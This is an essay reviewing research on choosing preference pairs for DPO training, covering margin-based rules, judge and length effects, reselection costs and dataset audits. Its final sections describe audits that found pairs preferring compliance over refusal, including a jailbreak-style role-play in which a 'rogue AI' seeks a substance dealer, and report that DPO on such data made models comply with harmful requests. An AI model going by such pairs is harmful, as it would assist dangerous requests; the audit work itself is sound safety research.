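The model-dependent rules measure the implicit margin at different points in training. Gao and colleagues seem to recommend large margins after training on other pairs, Huang and colleagues small margins before any training, and Zhang and colleagues middling margins after training on the pair itself. Two of these rules can therefore favor the same pair. Suppose a model at first gives two responses the same average log-probability per token. Alignment potential favors the pair, since the implicit margin is zero. If training on other pairs then raises the DPO margin to 2, the validation loss is only 0.13, and Selective DPO would probably keep the pair too. Both rules would be choosing pairs that the model has not learned but can learn easily.

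### Response quality and label noise

The results on explicit margins conflict more directly. Pang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on three groups of 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs and got the best results from the pairs with the widest gaps. Lee and colleagues trained the same base model with DPO on the same dataset, and the third of the data with the highest variability gave the worst AlpacaEval result of the groups they tried. Neither the model nor the training objective can explain the difference. The studies also scored answers differently, since Pang and colleagues used GPT-4's ratings, whereas Lee and colleagues measured similarity to an answer from GPT-4o. The table shows Lee and colleagues' AlpacaEval win rates for Llama, in percent.

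| Training data | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 18.2 | 17.5 |
| Random third | 13.5 | 4.9 |
| High variability | 8.6 | 4.2 |
| Low variability, low quality | 11.6 | 5.2 |
| Low variability, high quality | 17.7 | 25.2 |

Low variability alone helped little. The low-quality group also had low variability, but it did about as well as a random third with SimPO and worse with DPO. The quality of the responses made the difference. This agrees with Pan and colleagues, who found that raising the quality of the chosen responses helped much more than widening the gap between chosen and rejected responses. A rule based on gaps can therefore look good or bad depending on which responses have wide gaps under a given scorer. Only a test that varies the gap while holding the chosen responses fixed can separate the effect of the gap from the effect of response quality.

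A narrow gap in scores may mean that both responses are equally good, or that the scorer has ranked them in the wrong order. A reversed label harms DPO because it trains the model to make the better response less likely. It does much less harm when fine-tuning on the chosen response, provided that response is decent. Pang and colleagues think small-margin pairs harm DPO because their responses are so similar that both lose probability, but their results fit the wrong-label explanation equally well. Relabeling the narrow pairs with a more accurate judge and training on them again with DPO would help to decide, since the harm should mostly disappear if wrong labels caused it.

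### Judges and length

Pang and colleagues also retrained Selective DPO using the difficulty scores that Gao and colleagues released. The table gives AlpacaEval 2 win rates in percent, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

| Setting | DPO, length-controlled | Selective DPO, length-controlled | DPO, raw | Selective DPO, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, UltraFeedback | 9.4 | 8.9 | 16.8 | 30.4 |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 5.1 | 3.9 | 4.7 | 5.5 |
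| Qwen-2.5-7B, UltraFeedback | 2.4 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, Argilla-dpo-mix-7k | 2.9 | 3.6 | 12.2 | 5.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, own responses | 19.5 | 3.3 | 20.3 | 1.1 |

For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, Selective DPO nearly doubled the raw win rate but slightly lowered the length-corrected one, so the raw gain in this run seems to have come almost entirely from longer answers. The collapse in the last row looks more like a failed training run than an effect of the selection.

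Changing the judge can also reverse a ranking of the same trained models. Both papers report scores for Mistral models trained by SimPO's developers. Gao and colleagues took their scores from those developers, and in them SimPO beats DPO by 21.5 to 15.1 after the length correction. Pang and colleagues generated the answers again and used GPT-4.1 as the judge, which put DPO ahead by 5.1 to 4.3. The new answers may also have contributed to the reversal, but data selection did not, because the models were the same. Gains from different papers are therefore not comparable, even on the same benchmark.

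### Training objectives

Lee and colleagues' experiment does hold enough constant to test the effect of the training objective. Training the same model on the same third of the data beat training on the full dataset by 7.7 points with SimPO but fell 0.5 points short with DPO. The benefit of a selection can therefore depend on the objective. It also depended on the scorer. With SimPO, the recommended group reached 27.6% when ArmoRM supplied the scores and 16.3% when GPT-4 did. Both scorers are separate from the model being trained, so a model-independent rule can also produce a large gain.

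MixDPO provides a second controlled test, in which Pang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on the easier pairs, then either stopped, continued with DPO on the narrow pairs, or fine-tuned on the narrow pairs' chosen responses. Fine-tuning improved the length-controlled win rate without much loss in the raw one. The model and the pairs were the same, so the pairs' value depended on the loss. Part of the benefit may come from shorter answers, since they say that fine-tuning counteracts DPO's tendency to produce longer ones. When they used about half of the pairs for fine-tuning, the length-controlled win rate fell from 14.4% to 3.8%, below ordinary DPO's 9.4%.

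Experiments with several models provide less evidence about whether each model needs its own rule. Huang and colleagues gave each model different data, whereas Lee and colleagues trained two models on the same groups. With DPO, the recommended third scored 4.3 points higher than a random third for Llama but 0.2 points lower for Mistral. However, all of Mistral's DPO results were between 6.7% and 7.2%, so no selection could have made much difference.

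A better baseline for a model-dependent rule would be the same rule using another model's scores. Gao and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model did only slightly worse with a 3-billion-parameter model's ranking than with its own. Researchers could test LossDiff-IRM this way by choosing Llama's pairs with Qwen3's scores and leaving the validation pairs, tuning and judge unchanged. If Llama still averaged about 86%, the advantage over the reward-model filter would not come from matching the scores to the model.

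## What follows for datasets published once and used by many models

A team that publishes a preference dataset can't know which models others will train on it, so it can't select pairs to suit each model. It can publish one filtered set, or release everything it collected and leave the filtering to others. Teams that download the data can then select pairs again for each model, or keep only the prompts and have each model write new responses.

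| Practice | The publisher releases | Each team has to |
|---|---|---|
| One filtered set | The selected pairs | Train |
| Full pool | All responses, with scores and annotations | Form pairs, choose a cutoff and train |
| Reselection | The pairs | Train briefly, score every pair with its own model and train again |
| New responses | The prompts | Generate and score responses, form pairs and train |

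### One filtered set

Dolci, the open preference dataset behind the Olmo 3 models, is a recent example of the first practice. Ai2, the research institute that develops Olmo, publishes every chosen and rejected response, along with training recipes and intermediate versions of the models. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) describes the main instruction set, which has 259,922 pairs. Some follow Geng and colleagues' delta learning hypothesis, and others come from a scoring pipeline like UltraFeedback's, adapted to account for the gap between the two responses. Another 10,000 pairs are conversations with several turns.

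Ai2's recipe for preference training doesn't seem to depend on the size of the model. When Bhalla and colleagues reproduced the training, they used the same recipe for Olmo models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, and for Llama-3.1-8B, which comes from a different developer. But a chosen response that is much better than what the smaller Olmo model writes may be no better than what the larger one writes, and Geng and colleagues found that how a chosen response compares with the model's own writing affects how much the model gains.

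The main drawback of a filtered dataset is that people who download it can't restore the removed pairs. For example, if Gao and colleagues' 3-billion- and 14-billion-parameter models ranked pairs in the same order, a cutoff set for the smaller model would delete 17% of the dataset, all of it pairs the larger model could have used.

### The full pool

UltraFeedback has four scored responses per prompt, which can form six pairs. The binarized version keeps one of them. A team with all four responses can choose a pair with a wider or narrower score gap, or one with a better preferred response, without paying for new annotations. Argilla found faulty scores by comparing them with GPT-4's written critiques, which a plain list of pairs would not have included.

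Publishers can also share scores computed with models. Gao and colleagues released their difficulty scores, and Pang and colleagues reused them. If a publisher attached difficulty scores from a small and a large model, each team could choose its own cutoff with almost no extra work. This would be most useful if models differ more in how many pairs they can use than in which ones.

### What reselection costs

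How long it takes to score pairs with a team's own model depends mostly on whether the score needs gradients. Zhang and colleagues took ten hours to compute exact influence with Llama-3.2-1B on 5,000 training pairs and 3,000 validation pairs, or more than four seconds per pair. At that speed, exact influence would take about 75 hours on their full UltraFeedback data, even with this small model. LossDiff-IRM took only five minutes because it needs no gradients.

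The five minutes cover one forward pass (running the model on a pair without updating it) with the current model and one with the auxiliary model, but not the training of either. The table shows how many times each procedure trains on a pair when LossDiff-IRM keeps 64% of the 48,908 training pairs, assuming one epoch each for the warm-up and the auxiliary model.

| Stage | DPO on all pairs | LossDiff-IRM |
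|---|---|---|
| Warm-up on the training pairs | 0 | 48,908 |
| Auxiliary model on the validation pairs | 0 | 12,227 |
| Final training, two epochs | 97,816 | 62,602 |
| Total | 97,816 | 123,737 |

LossDiff-IRM therefore needs about 27% more training than ordinary DPO, even though its final run uses fewer pairs. Tuning adds much more, because a team that repeated the search over 16 combinations of cutoffs would need 16 final runs instead of one. The reason to reselect pairs is to get a better model, since reselecting doesn't save computation.

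### Generating new responses

RS-DPO, one of the competing methods that Zhang and colleagues tested, adapts the data to the model by replacing the responses. The SFT model generates several responses to each prompt, and an outside reward model scores them. RS-DPO then pairs responses with contrasting scores, marks the higher-scoring one as chosen, and trains the SFT model on these pairs with DPO. With eight responses to each of 48,908 prompts, the reward model has to score 391,264 responses.

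For Llama-3.1-8B, generating and scoring the responses took 4 hours 34 minutes on one H100, while selecting pairs with LossDiff-IRM took 2 hours 14 minutes. For Qwen3-8B-Base, the times were 4 hours 50 minutes and 2 hours 43 minutes. Zhang and colleagues say that RS-DPO takes longer with more responses per prompt or a larger reward model.

However, they describe the work of LossDiff-IRM as two forward passes per pair, so its times also seem to leave out the warm-up and the auxiliary training, neither of which RS-DPO needs. A training step takes roughly two to three times as much computation as a forward pass, so the 61,135 additional training passes in the table would add about three to four hours for Llama at the same speed. LossDiff-IRM would then be slower than RS-DPO.

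Generating new responses is not always worthwhile. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gained more from its own responses than from UltraFeedback's, but weaker models gained more from UltraFeedback's. Much of the generation may also be wasted, because methods such as *Less is More* generate responses to every prompt and then discard many of the pairs before training.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (not the group behind TIF) introduce DOTA in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs* (2026). It selects prompts before generating most of the responses, and is designed for online training, in which the model keeps generating new pairs as it learns. They argue that a wide explicit margin is a poor guide to a pair's value, because a model that already orders the pair well learns little from it. They instead measure value by the size of the pair's gradient, reasoning that a large gradient means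 the model has not yet learned the preference.

Computing gradients for every pair would be slow, so DOTA estimates their size with a measure called preference perplexity, which it computes in a single forward pass from the ratio of the probabilities the current model gives to the two responses. It leaves out the reference model on the grounds that online training can keep the current model close to it. The method works in rounds and generates responses for only a small subset of the prompts. In tests on LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen-3-4B and Qwen-3-1.7B, it cut the total computation to about a third without making the trained models worse.

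The size of a pair's gradient measures how strongly the pair would change the model, while influence also measures whether the change would help on validation data. A large gradient therefore doesn't show that a pair is useful. For example, a mislabeled pair can have a large gradient because the model orders the responses correctly. DOTA seems to favor pairs that Selective DPO would drop, although Selective DPO measures difficulty only after the model has learned from other pairs.

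### Scores that go out of date

Preference data selected using a model may become less suitable even for that model as it trains. For Llama-3.2-1B in the probing experiment, the correlation between the implicit reward margin and influence fell from 0.67 early in training to 0.06 after the fifth epoch, probably because pairs lose their influence once the model has learned them well.

The overlap coefficient between the pairs chosen by the margin and those chosen by exact influence fell from 0.70 after the first epoch to 0.55 after the fifth, so at least one of the two selections must have changed too. Combining the margin with the loss difference made the approximation more stable, but its overlap with the exact selection still fell from 0.77 to 0.67. These figures compare two scores at the same point in training. To find out how quickly a selection goes out of date, researchers would have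 to compare the exact selections from the first and fifth epochs.

LossDiff-IRM scores the pairs once and then trains on the selection for two epochs. Rescoring the pairs between epochs would add at least two hours each time for an 8-billion-parameter model. A list of selected pairs is therefore most useful if it comes with the version of the model that produced the scores.

### What reselection can lose

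If every team selects its own data, their experiments become harder to compare, because a difference in results could come from the data or the training method. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by also training every model on the full dataset. Teams could also publish the identifiers of the pairs they selected so others can repeat the run.

Reselection can also remove preferences that are unusual but sincere. Rules such as TIF and LossDiff-IRM use a validation set to decide which direction counts as an improvement. Suppose 80% of people prefer short answers and 20% prefer long ones, in both the training and validation pairs. If pairs favoring the short answer have direction 1 and pairs favoring the long one have direction −1, the validation direction is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The influence scores are 0.6 for the majority's pairs and −0.6 for the minority's. A rule that drops the lowest 20%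 would remove every minority pair, even though those labels correctly record what people prefer.

Model-independent filters can do the same, since a vote among reward models will tend to remove pairs that go against common tastes. If the publisher has released the full pool, another team can at least restore those pairs. It could also score each pair against separate validation sets for the two groups and keep the pairs that help with either.

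### How far the validation labels matter

To test how much LossDiff-IRM depends on its validation set, Zhang and colleagues randomly flipped between 10% and 40% of the validation labels and repeated the selection. The table gives win rates against each model's SFT version, averaged over the UltraFeedback test prompts, AlpacaEval and Vicuna-Bench.

| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
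| All pairs | 76.6 | 62.5 |
| Selected, no labels flipped | 86.0 | 68.7 |
| Selected, 10% flipped | 83.8 | 66.0 |
| Selected, 20% flipped | 80.2 | 65.8 |
| Selected, 30% flipped | 81.7 | 67.1 |
| Selected, 40% flipped | 79.4 | 66.0 |

Flipping labels reduced the benefit, but on average the selected pairs were still better than the full data. Zhang and colleagues think that middling pairs are less sensitive to noise. A simpler explanation is that random errors largely cancel. When the margins are near zero, flipping 40% of the labels leaves the validation gradient with about 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 of its length but pointing in roughly the same direction. With 12,227 validation pairs, that can be enough to rank the training pairs. The implicit margin, the other half of the rule, doesn't use the validation labels.

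Errors in the same direction would not cancel out. If the validation labels consistently favored longer answers, or the views of one group, more validation pairs would only make the selection follow that preference more reliably. The test therefore provides little evidence about contested preferences.

In a second test, the validation set also included about 10,000 pairs from another dataset, either OASST or GoldenHH. For the three Pythia models, this changed the average win rate by between −3.2 and +2.8 points, with no consistent gain. But more than half of the validation pairs still came from UltraFeedback, so this test doesn't show what would happen if the validation set represented quite different preferences.

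### Auditing a shared dataset

Publishing a dataset also lets outsiders look for pairs that teach something harmful. Bhalla and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire developed a way to do this before training. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, each ideally standing for one concept. They trained it on the activity of a supervised fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, then ran the Dolci pairs through the model and the autoencoder.

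For each pair, they recorded which features were active in one response but not in the other. A feature counted as +1 if it appeared only in the chosen response, −1 if it appeared only in the rejected one and 0 otherwise, and they averaged these values over groups of related features. They also sorted the pairs into 512 clusters by the content of both responses, ignoring which one was chosen. For each cluster of pairs and each group of features, they then computed

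difference = average value inside the cluster − average value in the other pairs

Suppose the refusal features average −0.3 in a cluster about dangerous requests and 0 elsewhere. The difference of −0.3 predicts that the model will learn to refuse such requests less often. Subtracting the average for the other pairs removes effects common to the whole dataset, such as chosen responses being longer. To filter out chance results, Bhalla and colleagues kept a difference only if it had the same sign in both halves of the data.

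They then trained the model with DPO and measured how its responses to Dolci prompts had changed. The predictions explained 90% of the variation in how much different groups of features changed (R² = 0.9). A second version, which predicts changes for particular kinds of prompt, had an R² of 0.58. The lower score is not very surprising, because many of those prompt clusters make up only about 0.1% of the data. Both results might be weaker on prompts unlike those in Dolci.

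One prediction was that the model would become less safe, and it did comply with more harmful requests after DPO. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* gives an example of the pairs involved. The prompt sets up a fictional world without ethics and asks the model to play a rogue AI and find a dealer who can supply a certain substance. The chosen response plays along, and the rejected one refuses.

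An earlier study, Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, measured how much such pairs contribute, using OLMo 2 7B and its 378,000 preference pairs rather than Dolci. Before DPO, the model refused harmful requests that came with a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit, but afterward it often complied. The researchers computed the average difference in the model's internal activity between the new, compliant responses and the old refusals. They then ranked the training pairs by how closely the difference in activity between the chosen and rejected responses matched the direction of this average.

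Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs and retraining reduced harmful responses by 63%. Swapping the labels on those pairs instead reduced harmful responses by 78%, but made performance on math problems slightly worse. Twenty language models had written the responses in the dataset, and leaving out the data from the worst four reduced harmful responses by 84%.

Ranking the pairs took about 12 hours on an H100, compared with 128 hours for a gradient-based method, but the 12 hours don't include building the direction. That step required 8,000 prompts, which Grok 4 wrote. Two versions of OLMo 2 7B each generated 100 responses per prompt with the formatting instruction and 100 without it, and GPT-5-mini scored all of the roughly 3.2 million responses. The method can help explain a problem after DPO, but it can't predict one beforehand because it needs a model that has already been through DPO.

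### Whether an audit holds for another model

Some of these audits' findings probably apply to many models. Bhalla and colleagues compared four models before and after DPO, and all four complied with more harmful requests afterwards. Three were trained on Dolci and the fourth, Llama-3.1-70B, on the Tülu 3 preference data. All four also refused fewer harmless requests, so part of the change was a general fall in refusals. Pairs in which a harmful answer is preferred to a refusal are also easy to recognize from their text, whichever model is trained on them.

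The size of the effect is less likely to carry over to other models. The predictions come from one model's internal features, and Goodfire notes that its online viewer for Dolci searches for differences that the base model represents before preference training. Another model may represent the same responses differently. In the OLMo 2 data, the preferred response complies with the request in some pairs and refuses in others, and two models could also respond to that conflict differently.

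The effects of the remedies also varied by model. Adding a term for refusals to the training objective was the only method Bhalla and colleagues tried that fairly consistently made all four models refuse more harmful requests without refusing more harmless ones. Filtering out the flagged data was less consistent. To test directly whether an audit carries over to another model, one could compare the predictions made with Llama's features with the changes in Olmo-3-7B after training on the same pairs. If the predictions still explained about 90% of the variation, one audit could serve both models.

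Even a correct audit of the preference pairs can miss part of the cause of a model's behavior. Bhalla and colleagues found a group of Dolci pairs that rewarded questionable fan fiction, and removed examples of such fan fiction by searching for typical phrases. Llama-3.1-8B still became more willing to write these stories after DPO. The supervised fine-tuning data contained a much larger group of similar examples, and Bhalla and colleagues suggest that other preference pairs strengthened what the model had already learned from those examples. A model with different fine-tuning data might have responded differently to the same pairs.
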